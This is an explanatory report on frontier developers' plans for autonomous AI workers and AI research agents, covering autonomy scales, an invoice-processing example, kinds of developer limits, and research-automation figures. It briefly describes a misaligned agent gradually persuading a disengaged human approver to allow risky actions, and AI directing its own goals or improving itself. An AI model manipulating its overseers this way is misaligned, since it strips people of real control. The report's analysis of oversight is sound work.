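# AI developers' plans for autonomous AI workers and the calls to stop short of them

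## What is an autonomous AI worker, and what would stopping short mean?

An autonomous AI worker is an AI system that takes on a whole job or workflow, from assignment to result, with little or no human involvement. Since 2024, several frontier developers (companies that train AI models among the most capable of their time) have said publicly that they want to build such workers, and some want the workers to do AI research. Researchers, campaigners and some of the companies' own staff have asked the developers to stop short of this, or at least to slow down. On 30 November 2026, two of the largest developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, proposed limits of their own. Understanding what any such limit would rule out requires distinguishing how capable a system is from how far it acts alone, which public discussion often confuses.

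### Agents, capability and autonomy

An AI agent pursues a goal by choosing and taking actions with tools, such as running code, editing files, filling in forms and sending messages, whereas a chatbot produces text and a person decides what to do with it. Definitions differ on borderline cases. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used products, counted a product as an agent only if it could reliably make at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions and had write access to a computer, so that it could change things. The difference matters for safety because an agent can do harm directly, while a chatbot mostly does harm when somebody acts on its output.

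Capability is what a system can do. Autonomy is how far it acts without a person directing, approving or checking its steps. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published, argue that developers choose the autonomy of an agent as a matter of design, and can choose it separately from capability. A very capable agent that must consult its user before every action has little autonomy. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has a great deal of it if it runs all day in the background and nobody looks. (They add a third notion, agency, for the range of things an agent's tools let it reach. The calculator agent has little agency and much autonomy.)

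Companies already use this separation. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, describe two systems at the oil company ExxonMobil, where all six of them work. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling-sensor data. They judge it able to plan and finish a repair from a stated goal, but the company lets it act only under supervision because an unsupervised repair can corrupt other data systems downstream. The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It could carry out tasks, but the company allows it only to advise because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once it is installed in a well. These are only two cases, and the company is rating its own software, but they show capable systems being restricted for ordinary business reasons.

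Capability and autonomy are partly linked. Zheng and colleagues treat capability as an upper limit on the autonomy a firm could sensibly grant, and the firm then chooses a level at or below that limit. A weak system can still run alone if its task is narrow enough. Better models therefore widen the range of autonomy available, but the developer and the customer have to decide which level to use.

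### A scale built on the user's role

Engineers have ranked degrees of automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely controlled undersea machines, and to the levels of driving automation that carmakers use. Several scales now exist for AI agents, and they measure different things. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium, distinguishes scales based on the agent's performance, scales based on the agent's role, and a scale by Feng and colleagues based on the user's role. OpenAI's five levels, which end in AI that does the work of an organization, mostly rank capability. Researchers at the AI company Hugging Face use their own scale to argue against its top level.

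The user-role scale is the most useful for present purposes because it records what is left for a person to do.

| Level | User's role | What the agent does | What the user can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps on request | Plan and drive all the work |
| 2 | Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the user | Edit the agent's work, take over any task |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads the work over long stretches and asks for expertise and preferences | Comment, pause, request changes |
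| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it meets an obstacle or an action that needs sign-off | Approve, refuse, supply a missing password |
| 5 | Observer | Makes every decision and works around obstacles | Read the log, use an emergency off-switch |

The term "consultant" is easy to misread because here it refers to the human, while the agent leads. On an older scale by Morris and colleagues, the AI is the consultant and the human is in charge.

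Products at the upper levels are already on sale. When Staufer and colleagues applied the scale to their 30 products, chat assistants mostly came out at levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at 4 to 5. On business platforms, people design an agent with help at level 1 or 2, and the finished agent then often runs at levels 3 to 5, triggered by an incoming email or a change in a database. Four of the 30 products ran autonomously but had no documented way to stop an agent. The survey relied on public documents and demonstrations up to the end of 2025, with no experimental testing, so its ratings describe how the products were meant to work. In HubSpot's Breeze, one of the products surveyed, the business customer sets the level. Breeze requires approval for actions by default, but the customer can configure agents that run in the background without it.

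### One job at five levels

Suppose a manufacturer receives a few hundred supplier invoices a week. Someone has to read each one, check it against the order, approve it, pay it, and argue with the supplier when the figures don't match. Suppose also that one AI model is good enough to do all of this, and the only thing that varies is what the firm lets it do alone.

At level 1, a clerk opens an invoice and clicks a button, and the software copies the supplier, amounts and line items into the right fields. She decides everything else. The original invoice is on the screen beside the fields, so she can correct a misread figure before it has any effect.

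At level 2, the software watches the mailbox and drafts the accounting entry, while the clerk edits the drafts and handles the awkward ones. Microsoft sells something close to this. According to Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent*, the product extracts the invoice data, looks for the supplier among the firm's existing ones, suggests which accounts to charge and creates a draft. It never posts an invoice without explicit human approval, which gives the clerk a chance to catch mistakes. New suppliers get a further check. According to Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview*, a new supplier's record stays blocked until a person releases it, because firms usually phone the supplier's finance department to confirm the bank details. Microsoft calls the product autonomous, which is fair in that it starts work unprompted, but people still make every decision that changes the books.

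In this process, the agent's work alternates with a supervisor's reviews. According to the overview, Microsoft also intends to make some of the steps optional in time, depending on configuration. A customer could then let the agent work longer without review by changing a setting, even if the model had not improved.

At level 3 the agent runs the queue. It matches invoices to orders and contracts, settles the routine matches itself, and prepares the week's payments. It asks the accounts manager about things it cannot know, such as whether the purchasing department agreed to a price rise over the phone. She decides the points it raises and releases the batch. She can catch errors in the cases that come to her, but she will find errors in the others only if she looks for them.

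Much therefore depends on which cases the agent raises. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI models build agents, includes a task in which the agent has to screen 60 invoices and flag those that a person should stop and review. The model building the agent gets no examples of several kinds of fault, so it has to learn the rule by asking the customer. Catching the faulty invoices counts for 30 per cent of the score, as much as overall accuracy, and the benchmark's description calls a miss the costly error. A false alarm takes a few minutes of a reviewer's time, but a missed invoice never reaches the reviewer.

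At level 4 the agent approves and pays every invoice that fits the rules, and it stops for a person's signature only in cases such as payments above $10,000 or payments to a changed bank account. Feng and colleagues worry about rubber-stamping, in which an approver who has grown used to saying yes stops reading what she approves. If the agent makes a wrong payment that needed no signature, whoever notices is likely to be outside the process, such as an auditor some months later or the supplier. A supplier will complain quickly about an underpayment but has less reason to mention being paid twice.

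At level 5, the agent also settles disputes without anyone approving its decisions. It accepts a part-delivery, withholds a payment, or offers a compromise, and tries something else if the supplier refuses. People at the firm wrote the policy beforehand, and they can read the log and switch the agent off, but switching it off doesn't recover payments already made. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes between whether a person must approve an action, which depends on the design, and whether anyone can undo it, which depends on the action. At any level, a draft is easy to delete and a bank transfer is hard to recover, so errors are harder to correct when the payment comes before the check. Zheng and colleagues expect failures at the top of their own scale to come more from badly designed policy and gaps in accountability than from mistakes in execution. For example, a wrongly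 written discount rule would apply to every supplier until someone read the log.

The components of an autonomous AI worker exist. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) lists separate agents within one business system that capture invoices, validate them against orders and contracts, detect duplicates, execute payments and resolve discrepancies with suppliers' statements. These functions don't determine how autonomous the system is, though, because the same payment agent can wait for a signature or pay without one.

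The invoice system becomes an autonomous AI worker somewhere within level 4, when people sign off only on the exceptions, and it is clearly one at level 5. The level 1 reader is not an autonomous AI worker, however accurate it gets. Neither is a program that removes duplicates all night with nobody watching, because it does only a small part of the job.

### Four kinds of limit

Say the company that makes the invoice software promises restraint. It could be promising any of four quite different things.

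An autonomy ceiling is a limit on independent action that a developer promises not to exceed in what it builds or offers, however capable its systems become. For example, a developer might promise that none of its agents will release a payment without a person's approval. Feng and colleagues propose an "autonomy certificate" that could make a limit like this checkable. An outside body would test the agent and certify the highest level of autonomy at which it may operate with given tools in a given environment, and a change to the tools or environment would require a renewal. Microsoft's rule against posting invoices without approval resembles a ceiling, but it covers only one product, so Microsoft could still sell another agent that posts them without approval.

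A capability limit restricts how capable a system may become, regardless of how independently it operates. The software company might promise never to train a model that negotiates better than a skilled human buyer, but customers could still let its models negotiate unsupervised.

A pace limit restricts how fast development may proceed but sets no end point. Anthropic announced one on 30 November. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports a 14-day waiting period before the company uses a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of future models. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. It doesn't restrict what the model does after the 14 days, and it never specifies how closely people must supervise the work.

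Under a safeguard condition, a developer may cross a threshold once it has shown that its protections are adequate. Zheng and colleagues give a small-scale example: a firm can begin with an agent that only recommends repairs, build up its ability to reverse mistakes, and then let the agent carry out repairs under supervision. The firm observes the threshold but expects to cross it. OpenAI's proposal of the same day combines a safeguard condition with a capability limit. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, OpenAI's leaders want limits on how far superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people across most kinds of thinking, may exceed human abilities, with safeguards in place before systems cross each threshold.

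A company that adopts the other three without a ceiling can keep its word and still end up with an agent that works without human approval. For example, the software company might hold its model to the standard of a skilled accountant, wait a year between versions, and allow unsupervised payment only after the agent has handled 50,000 test invoices with fewer errors than the customer's staff. If the agent passes in the third year, it can then match, approve, pay and settle disputes with nobody signing, and the company will have broken no promise, because only a ceiling would have ruled this out. Conversely, a company with only a ceiling could train the most capable model it can, as fast as it can, so long as a person releases each payment.

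The sections that follow sort every promise by these four kinds, and a promise that mixes two of them counts under both. The wording of any apparent autonomy ceiling needs a closer look, because a ceiling can provide little protection. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, "human or AI", so an agent at level 4 may be getting its approvals from another agent. Even human approval may add little protection. They compare an agent that earns revenue on its own with one that needs a single easy approval to do the same, and judge the risks similar. They also suggest that a misaligned agent, one whose aims run contrary to its user's, could gradually persuade a disengaged approver to allow risky actions. If so, a ceiling's protection depends partly on capability after all, since a more persuasive agent gets more past the same approver.

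Capping agents' autonomy also has drawbacks. Feng and colleagues note that a person's intervention can make the result worse when the information is too complex for people to follow, and they think level 5 may be justifiable in a closed environment where an agent's actions can't affect the outside world. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), by researchers at Hugging Face, argues that risks to people rise as they hand over more control.

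The ceiling could cover only the agents a developer sells, or also the ones it uses itself. If it covered only products, a developer could sell invoice software that always waits for a signature while leaving research agents running all night at level 5 in its own laboratory.

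## What kinds of AI worker have the developers said they want to build?

Developers have said they want to build AI agents both to sell and to use in their own laboratories. Their statements deserve different weight depending on the source. A plan that a company publishes as its own is an official goal, and outsiders can hold the company to it. An essay or post by a chief executive shows what that person has in mind, but the company may never have adopted it. A press report about a staff meeting is weaker still unless the company confirms it. The best-known phrases mostly come from essays, posts and meetings.

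### OpenAI's five levels

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, showed its staff a five-level scale of progress at a company-wide meeting in July 2024. PYMNTS, a business news site, dates the meeting to 9 July and the first press account, Bloomberg's *OpenAI scale ranks progress toward `human-level' problem solving*, to 11 July. Bloomberg also reproduced an OpenAI document with the definitions, which Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* repeated:

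1. Chatbots: AI with conversational language
2. Reasoners: human-level problem-solving
3. Agents: systems that can take actions
4. Innovators: AI that can aid in invention
5. Organizations: AI that can do the work of an organization

An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed to Bloomberg that the company had shared the scale with employees and that executives had placed OpenAI at level 1, close to level 2. Bloomberg described the scale as a work in progress, which OpenAI's leaders might change after hearing from employees, investors and the board. OpenAI didn't announce a date for level 5 or promise to build it, but the company presumably wants to get there, since it is measuring its progress towards it.

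The definition of level 3 is loose enough to cover a program that adds an entry to a calendar. Bloomberg more specifically describes level 3 systems as spending several days taking actions on a user's behalf, but that length of time doesn't show how often they would have to check with the user.

Level 5 is even vaguer. "The work of an organization" could mean everything an organization does, including deciding what to sell and whom to hire, or only the work the staff do while human owners or managers give the orders. Axios noted that the definitions don't mention AI acting on its own initiative without human direction. OpenAI's older definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), quoted in Goldman (2024), *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, does describe an "autonomous" system, one that "outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". But as Goldman complains,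 AGI appears nowhere on the scale, so it's unclear whether OpenAI would count level 4 or level 5 as AGI, or only something beyond both.

### Agents that "join the workforce"

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in *Reflections*, a January 2025 post on his personal blog, that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and "materially change the output of companies". Some coverage made his forecast sound more certain. NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, reported that agents "will" join the workforce, and attributed to Altman the view that agents able to set goals and make autonomous decisions were closer than ever. Altman's post doesn't mention agents setting goals. He didn't describe what the agents would do or who would supervise them, and in the next paragraph he turned to superintelligence, which he called OpenAI's next aim.

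The product plans of the time were more modest. In *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, written a year later, Newport recalls that OpenAI's chief product officer, Kevin Weil, said ChatGPT would soon do tasks such as filling out paperwork and booking hotel rooms. A person whose job includes those tasks would still have most of the job left. Newport's title implies that the forecast failed in 2025, but it is still good evidence of what OpenAI was trying to build.

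### OpenAI's plan of June 2026

OpenAI's fullest official statement came on 8 June 2026. Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, which OpenAI published under the label "our plan", named three main goals. (Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist.)

The first is to build an automated AI researcher, which would speed up research and take over more and more of it but stay "steerable, accountable, and connected to people". Altman and Pachocki believe that by March 2028 AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research alongside the company's researchers.

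The second goal is to accelerate the economy by speeding up scientific progress and raising productivity and growth, while working to ensure that the gains are widely shared. The third is to "give everyone on Earth a personal AGI" to use however they choose.

Of the three, only the researcher is clearly a worker with a job. The economic goal is a result that could come from agents that replace staff or from tools that make existing staff faster. The personal AGI sounds like an assistant, but Altman and Pachocki don't say how much it would do without asking.

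They write that "entirely automating everything is not the future we want" and that it would be unfulfilling and dangerous. They expect the human role to become more important as systems become more capable. People would set direction, make trade-offs, apply judgment, and bring values, taste, care and responsibility to the work. In the long term, a key role for people would be "deciding what is worth doing".

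The June plan pulls back from level 5 if level 5 meant that AI would also take over an organization's choices. Managers make those choices when they set direction and weigh trade-offs, and Altman and Pachocki now reserve that work for people. If level 5 meant only that agents would do the rest of the work, nothing has changed, because a business in which agents do all the work and one person decides what is worth doing fits both level 5 and the June plan. OpenAI could supply thousands of such businesses without having automated "everything".

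The supplier-invoice example from the previous section shows that the plan's wording rules out little. Even at level 5 of the user-role scale, the people who wrote the firm's payment policy set the direction, applied their judgment and decided what was worth doing before the first invoice arrived. The plan does not exclude this arrangement because it names no decisions that require a person.

On balance the plan looks like a new description of the same destination, though the case is not closed. Calling full automation dangerous goes beyond a change of tone, and a company that has said so in its own plan will find it harder to defend products that leave people with nothing to decide. OpenAI may also have quietly dropped the scale. Altman and Pachocki don't mention the five levels, and neither did Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, a statement of 26 April that gives the company's goal as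 putting "truly general AI in the hands of as many people as possible". Silence of this kind can't show whether OpenAI abandoned level 5 or merely stopped using the name. (The April principles do promise "autonomy", but it is the users' own freedom to use the products as they like.)

### Anthropic's "country of geniuses"

Anthropic's best-known description of an AI worker is in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He gives a fairly exact definition of what he calls powerful AI, and sums it up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

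The model would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. It could use all the tools a remote worker has, including text, audio, video, a mouse and keyboard, and the internet. It would have no body but could operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. The resources used to train it could run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The copies could work independently on unrelated tasks or work together as human colleagues do.

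Such a system is a worker because of what it does alone. Amodei writes that someone could give it tasks that take "hours, days, or weeks", and that it would do them autonomously, as a smart employee would, "asking for clarification as necessary". The system itself would judge when clarification is necessary. This puts the person at level 3 or 4 on the user-role scale, as a consultant or approver. The level depends on whether anyone must sign anything off, which Amodei doesn't specify.

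The speed makes supervision harder than the comparison with an employee suggests. If a copy works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, a manager who checks once a day has 10 to 100 days' worth of human work to review from that copy alone. Amodei expects the physical world to slow things down, because cells and animals grow at their own pace, clinical trials take years, and some of the delay can't be eliminated. An AI biologist would spend a good deal of its time waiting, as human biologists do, while an AI accountant or programmer would wait much less.

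His most detailed description of the job also comes from biology. He proposes a "virtual biologist" that performs all the tasks biologists do, rather than a tool for analysing data. It would design experiments and run them by controlling laboratory robots or by telling people what to do, much as the head of a laboratory instructs graduate students. It would also invent new methods of measurement. Unlike in many accounts of AI at work, the agent would direct people for at least some of the work.

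None of this is an official goal of Anthropic. Amodei published the essay on his own website, and in it he assumes that powerful AI will arrive and asks what good it might do in the following five to ten years. But he does want the future he describes, which he calls something to fight for, and he runs the company that would build it.

In January 2026, Amodei repeated his earlier definition nearly word for word in *The Adolescence of Technology*, including the weeks of autonomous work. He had first used it to describe the benefits of such a system, and now used it to introduce a much longer account of the risks. He asked readers to imagine 50 million such geniuses appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027, and to consider what a national security adviser should fear. His first worry was what the geniuses themselves might intend.

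In the second essay, Amodei also wrote that AI was already writing much of Anthropic's code, and that the company might be one or two years from the point where one generation of AI autonomously builds the next. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* that Amodei predicted human-level AI within two years, but Amodei allowed in the essay that powerful AI could be "considerably further out". Kahn also reported a forecast that AI will eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Amodei wants to steer Anthropic's customers towards doing more with the staff they have, but concedes that any competitive AI company will have to serve some customers who want to cut staff.

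### Meta: an agent for every person

Meta, which owns Facebook and WhatsApp, presents its aim as the alternative to these plans. In *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter of 30 July 2025, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that others in the industry wanted to direct superintelligence centrally towards "automating all valuable work". He wrote that Meta would instead give each person a superintelligence to help with goals that the person chose. The short letter says little about what the system would do beyond knowing its owner well and seeing and hearing through devices such as glasses.

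Meta's longer essay of 10 August 2026, *The Future is for Everyone*, is more concrete. In it, everyone would have an agent working "24/7 on your behalf" on relationships, health, career, finances and running the home. Zuckerberg's own agent monitors his sleep, watches him train, plans recipes for weekend baking with his daughter and orders the ingredients. Osmonbekov (2026), writing in Fortune, called this a more domestic vision than that of rivals whose agents automate work tasks. Both documents count as official goals because Zuckerberg signed them as chief executive, published them on Meta's site and wrote about what Meta will build.

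The domestic label fits Zuckerberg's examples better than his plan. His slogan is "Invention, not automation", but he also expects companies to shrink, with small numbers of people using such agents to run "companies at significant scale". He thinks there will be more companies and more employment overall. Even so, a firm of five people that does what now takes five hundred would have handed most of its work to agents. It would be close to OpenAI's "Organizations", though Zuckerberg describes it from the position of the five people. He also expects AI to help researchers by working "over weeks or months" to test and refine hypotheses. That is at least as long as anything in Amodei's definition, though Zuckerberg doesn't claim that nobody will intervene in that time.

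### Microsoft: specialists on a short lead

Microsoft announced a different aim on 6 November 2025, when it set up a superintelligence team under Mustafa Suleyman, the head of its AI division. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) proposed systems that are "problem-oriented and tend towards the domain specific", in contrast to an unbounded entity "with high degrees of autonomy". The AI would be subordinate and controllable, and would "support and grow human roles, not take them away". He named three initial applications: a companion for anyone who wants one, expert medical diagnosis, and clean energy.

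Suleyman uses medicine as his example. Microsoft's diagnostic system scored 85 per cent on case challenges published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and Microsoft says human doctors score about 20 per cent at most on them. Diagnosis is a large part of a doctor's work but not all of it, and he expects clinicians to welcome the extra support.

Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, reported that Microsoft would accept less than maximum capability in return for human control. Suleyman told him that accelerating at all costs "would just be a crazy suicide mission". Suleyman's essay sets out an official goal for the division he runs, and of all these statements it comes closest to making limited independence part of the aim. In it, he asks for "real restrictions on autonomy".

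He doesn't specify the restrictions, however, and a "domain specific" system can still work entirely alone. A narrow medical program, for example, could read scans, decide on a treatment and order the drugs without involving a doctor. Microsoft has since said more about limits, which a later section covers. Its business software is also slightly at odds with the essay, since Microsoft intends to make some of the review steps in its invoice agent optional.

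### xAI: a software company run by agents

Elon Musk's company xAI has aimed most openly at the whole organization. On 22 August 2025 Musk announced Macrohard, a joke on Microsoft's name, in a post on his social network X. NDTV quotes him inviting people to help build a "purely AI software company". Software companies such as Microsoft make no physical hardware, he argued, so in principle "it should be possible to simulate them entirely with AI". (Microsoft does sell hardware, including its own computers, but the argument needs only that a software firm's work happens on screens.)

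Macrohard began as an executive's remark, but by February 2026 it was part of xAI's structure. Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026) describes a staff meeting, which Musk made public, where he listed Macrohard as one of xAI's four core areas and described it as a software company that digital agents would run. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *xAI and Tesla Launch “Macrohard,” a Playful Dig at Microsoft* outlines the technical design. xAI's language model Grok acts as a high-level "navigator", while a Tesla agent interprets live video of a computer screen and operates the keyboard and mouse. Because such an agent needs no special connection to each program, it can in principle use any software an office worker can, which is why Musk could plausibly talk about simulating a whole firm.

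Fortune (2026) reported in March that xAI had paused Macrohard after the project's leader, Toby Pohlen, left within weeks of his appointment. The project reappeared in May in a filing that SpaceX, Musk's rocket company and by then xAI's owner, made ahead of selling shares to the public. Electrek (2026) quotes the filing, which describes a platform that can fully emulate digital workflows, from coding to "entire business processes", and elsewhere uses the phrase "fully AI-operated". Companies have legal reasons to be careful in such filings, so this is firmer evidence of intent than a post on X. But the same passage also mentions "augmenting human operation of computers", a much smaller ambition, and Electrek complains that the filing gives no details. The filing leaves unclear whether xAI means to replace a software company's staff or sell them a better assistant.

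### Google DeepMind's ladder

Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, is the hardest to place. Its researchers published their own scale in November 2023, before OpenAI's. Goldman lists the scale's five levels as emerging, competent, expert, virtuoso and superhuman, and points out that doing the work of an organization is not among them. The levels rank how well a system performs across a wide range of tasks, so a superhuman system could be an adviser that never acts. The scale also comes from a research paper, which doesn't commit Google to building a system at the top level. The scale therefore doesn't show whether Google wants more or less independent AI workers than OpenAI does.

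### How the aims compare

| Developer and date | Standing | Longest work described | Scope | Role left to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2024 | Internal scale, confirmed by a spokesperson | Several days (level 3) | Up to a whole organization (level 5) | Not stated |
| OpenAI, June 2026 | Official goal | Not stated | AI research, plus a personal AGI for everyone | Direction, trade-offs, judgment, deciding what is worth doing |
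| Anthropic, October 2024 and January 2026 | Chief executive's essays | Weeks | Nearly all work possible through a computer, by millions of copies | Assigning tasks, answering questions, some physical work |
| Meta, August 2026 | Official goal | Round the clock; weeks or months in research | A person's affairs, up to companies with very few staff | Choosing goals |
| Microsoft, November 2025 | Official goal of its AI division | Not stated | Particular fields, such as medicine | Control of a subordinate system |
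| xAI, August 2025 to May 2026 | Chief executive's statements, then a share filing | Not stated | A whole software company | Unclear |

How long an agent works is a poor guide to how independent it is. "24/7" describes when Meta's agent is running, and an agent that runs all night but asks before it orders flour is more closely supervised than one that works for an hour and pays a supplier without asking. Amodei's definition is the most informative here because it covers both how long the system works and when it interrupts, which is when it needs to ask something.

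The companies' aims are more similar in scope than their descriptions of each other suggest. OpenAI's fifth level and Macrohard both explicitly describe AI doing the work of a whole organization. Amodei's millions of cooperating copies would amount to an organization, and Zuckerberg's very small companies would be nearly the same, with a few people still in them. Suleyman's aim is the exception, because he starts from particular problems. The more practical difference is that Meta's AI would take orders from individuals, while Macrohard's would perhaps take them only from the owner.

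When the developers do give people a role, it is mostly choosing goals and exercising judgment. They are much vaguer about who checks an agent's work before it takes effect, and this check separates the middle of the user-role scale from its upper end. Altman and Pachocki's sentence about deciding what is worth doing is consistent with both an agent that waits for a person's approval and one that doesn't.

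The human role is least certain inside the laboratories. OpenAI plans for its automated researcher to work alongside its own staff and remain steerable. Zuckerberg publicly argues that people should direct AI, but he makes an exception for recursive self-improvement. He says a laboratory that won't let its AI direct substantial computing power towards improving itself will fall behind, so Meta must set aside enough for this to stay competitive. In his view, people need to direct only "the significant majority" of intelligence. The rest, by his definition, would be AI "directing and advancing its own goals", which would make it more independent than anything Meta proposes to put in people's homes. He doesn't consider AI pursuing its own goals harmful in itself so long as the overall balance of power favours people, but he wants laboratories to watch such systems closely and to coordinate if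 they see signs of harm.

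## How far have OpenAI and Anthropic got towards AI that does AI research?

An AI system that does AI research differs from the other AI workers developers want to build because it produces better AI. A better invoice agent only helps a firm pay its suppliers with fewer mistakes, but a better research agent can help build the next research agent, as well as the next invoice agent, programmer and biologist. A developer that built a successful research agent would probably reach its other aims sooner. The developer also uses this agent in-house, so no customer decides how much it may do alone.

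This loop is called recursive self-improvement. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that some writers apply the term to any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which could include almost every technology in history, while others reserve it for a technology that has fully automated the process. Here, full recursive self-improvement means that AI systems design and build their successors without human involvement. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic claims to have reached it.

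### Where people still stand in the loop

In AI research, somebody has an idea for a better model, writes code to test it, runs experiments, judges the results, and puts whatever worked into the next model, which then helps with the next round. Agents have taken over much more of some steps than of others.

People still supply most of the direction. In *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), OpenAI sorted the text from its coding agents by phase of research. Agent use grew in every phase between January and August, but high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of the total. This is limited evidence that people do most of the planning, since a decision takes far fewer words than a program. OpenAI also states that people set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

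Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes a test of research judgment. Anthropic took 129 moments from real working sessions at which a researcher had gone off course, showed Claude models only the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, then compared the suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred the model's suggestion 51 per cent of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Cunningham and colleagues count this among the best evidence that AI progress could accelerate. But the test covered only moments at which the researcher was already making a mistake. When Anthropic repeated it on 127 moments at which the researcher had made a strong move, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time.

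Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the lines it merged into its production code in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Its leaders' estimate of 90 per cent or more includes scripts and experimental code. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Engineers now direct and review more than they type, and reviewing has become a bottleneck. An automated Claude reviewer also checks proposed changes.

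Agents do best at experiments when a person has fixed the goal and the measure of success. Anthropic gives each new model a small training program and asks it to make the program run faster. Claude Opus 4 sped it up about threefold in May 2025 and Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the original program was, so these figures don't show how much the models would speed up real training.

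In a more ambitious trial, Claude agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Results were scored by how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97 per cent in 800 cumulative hours, at a cost of about $18,000. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

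The last step, making the next model, remains a human decision. OpenAI states that people decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system, but agents have begun to do some of the work. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that OpenAI advertised in July that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the post-training of a smaller model (refining it after its main training) and had saved researchers several weeks. They add that OpenAI's 81-page system card, which reports a model's tests and risks, doesn't mention this.

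### OpenAI's intern and its researcher

In an October 2025 livestream, Altman said it was "plausible" that OpenAI would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. He called these objectives the core thrust of OpenAI's research programme. The June 2026 plan made the automated researcher one of the company's three main goals, and on 6 September OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached the intern-level target.

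OpenAI uses "research intern" to mean a system that handles "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take an experienced researcher several days. People still have to choose the research question, which is the hardest part of research. OpenAI didn't say what success rate a system must reach to qualify, so outsiders can't check the claim against a standard.

The claim can be compared with OpenAI's other figures. The company used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at tasks researchers gave them, and grouped the tasks by how long they would have taken a person. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but a person intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. OpenAI adds that agents need more steering as tasks become more complex, so the tasks of several days that the definition includes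 probably needed at least as much help. These figures don't contradict the claim, since human interns also get corrected during the day, and agents may have needed less help by September than the six-month figure implies. But an agent that needs correcting within one working day is still far from completing a project alone.

The best-known number in the post is that the research organisation uses "3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every workday of human labor". OpenAI added up the time its agents spent running in mid-August, divided it into eight-hour days, and compared the result with the days its staff worked. As recently as May, the agents' total was smaller than the staff's. The figure counts running time, so eight hours spent on a dead end add as much as eight hours spent finding an important bug. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported it as more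 than three days of research "output" for each human day, a much stronger claim. OpenAI warns that overall progress probably won't keep pace with such measures, because the tasks that agents do badly take up more and more of the researchers' time.

OpenAI and the press also describe the 2028 researcher differently. OpenAI says it aims to build a researcher that works "under human supervision". Kahn describes a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input or supervision. OpenAI's post does not describe the system that way, and its statement that people still set the priorities is about 2026.

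The two accounts could both be true. A manager could assign a broad topic, such as cheaper training, and let the system choose every question within it while still supervising it. Supervision could mean approving each experiment before it runs, which is level 4 or lower on the user-role scale, or reading a log and being able to switch the system off, which is level 5. OpenAI's wording also loosens between the two goals, since the intern works under human "direction" and the researcher under human "supervision". Pachocki, its chief scientist, wrote in a separate post, which Kahn quotes, that the challenge is to get there "in a way that keeps people a part of the continued improvement process". That rules out full recursive self-improvement, but people could be part of the process and still have very little to decide.

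OpenAI hasn't settled how far it wants to go. It calls progress towards "aligned" recursive self-improvement important for its mission, but admits that it doesn't yet know how to reach the full version safely. It also writes that the benefits of automated research don't mean it should necessarily pursue rapid self-improvement.

### What Anthropic means when Claude "leads"

Anthropic published its own measure on 17 September. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the company's index uses a six-step scale by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI. At AL0, AI plays no part in a task. At AL3, it "collaborates", doing large portions of the task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL5, it finds the problem, decides what to do, develops and tests a solution, and deploys it,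 all without human involvement.

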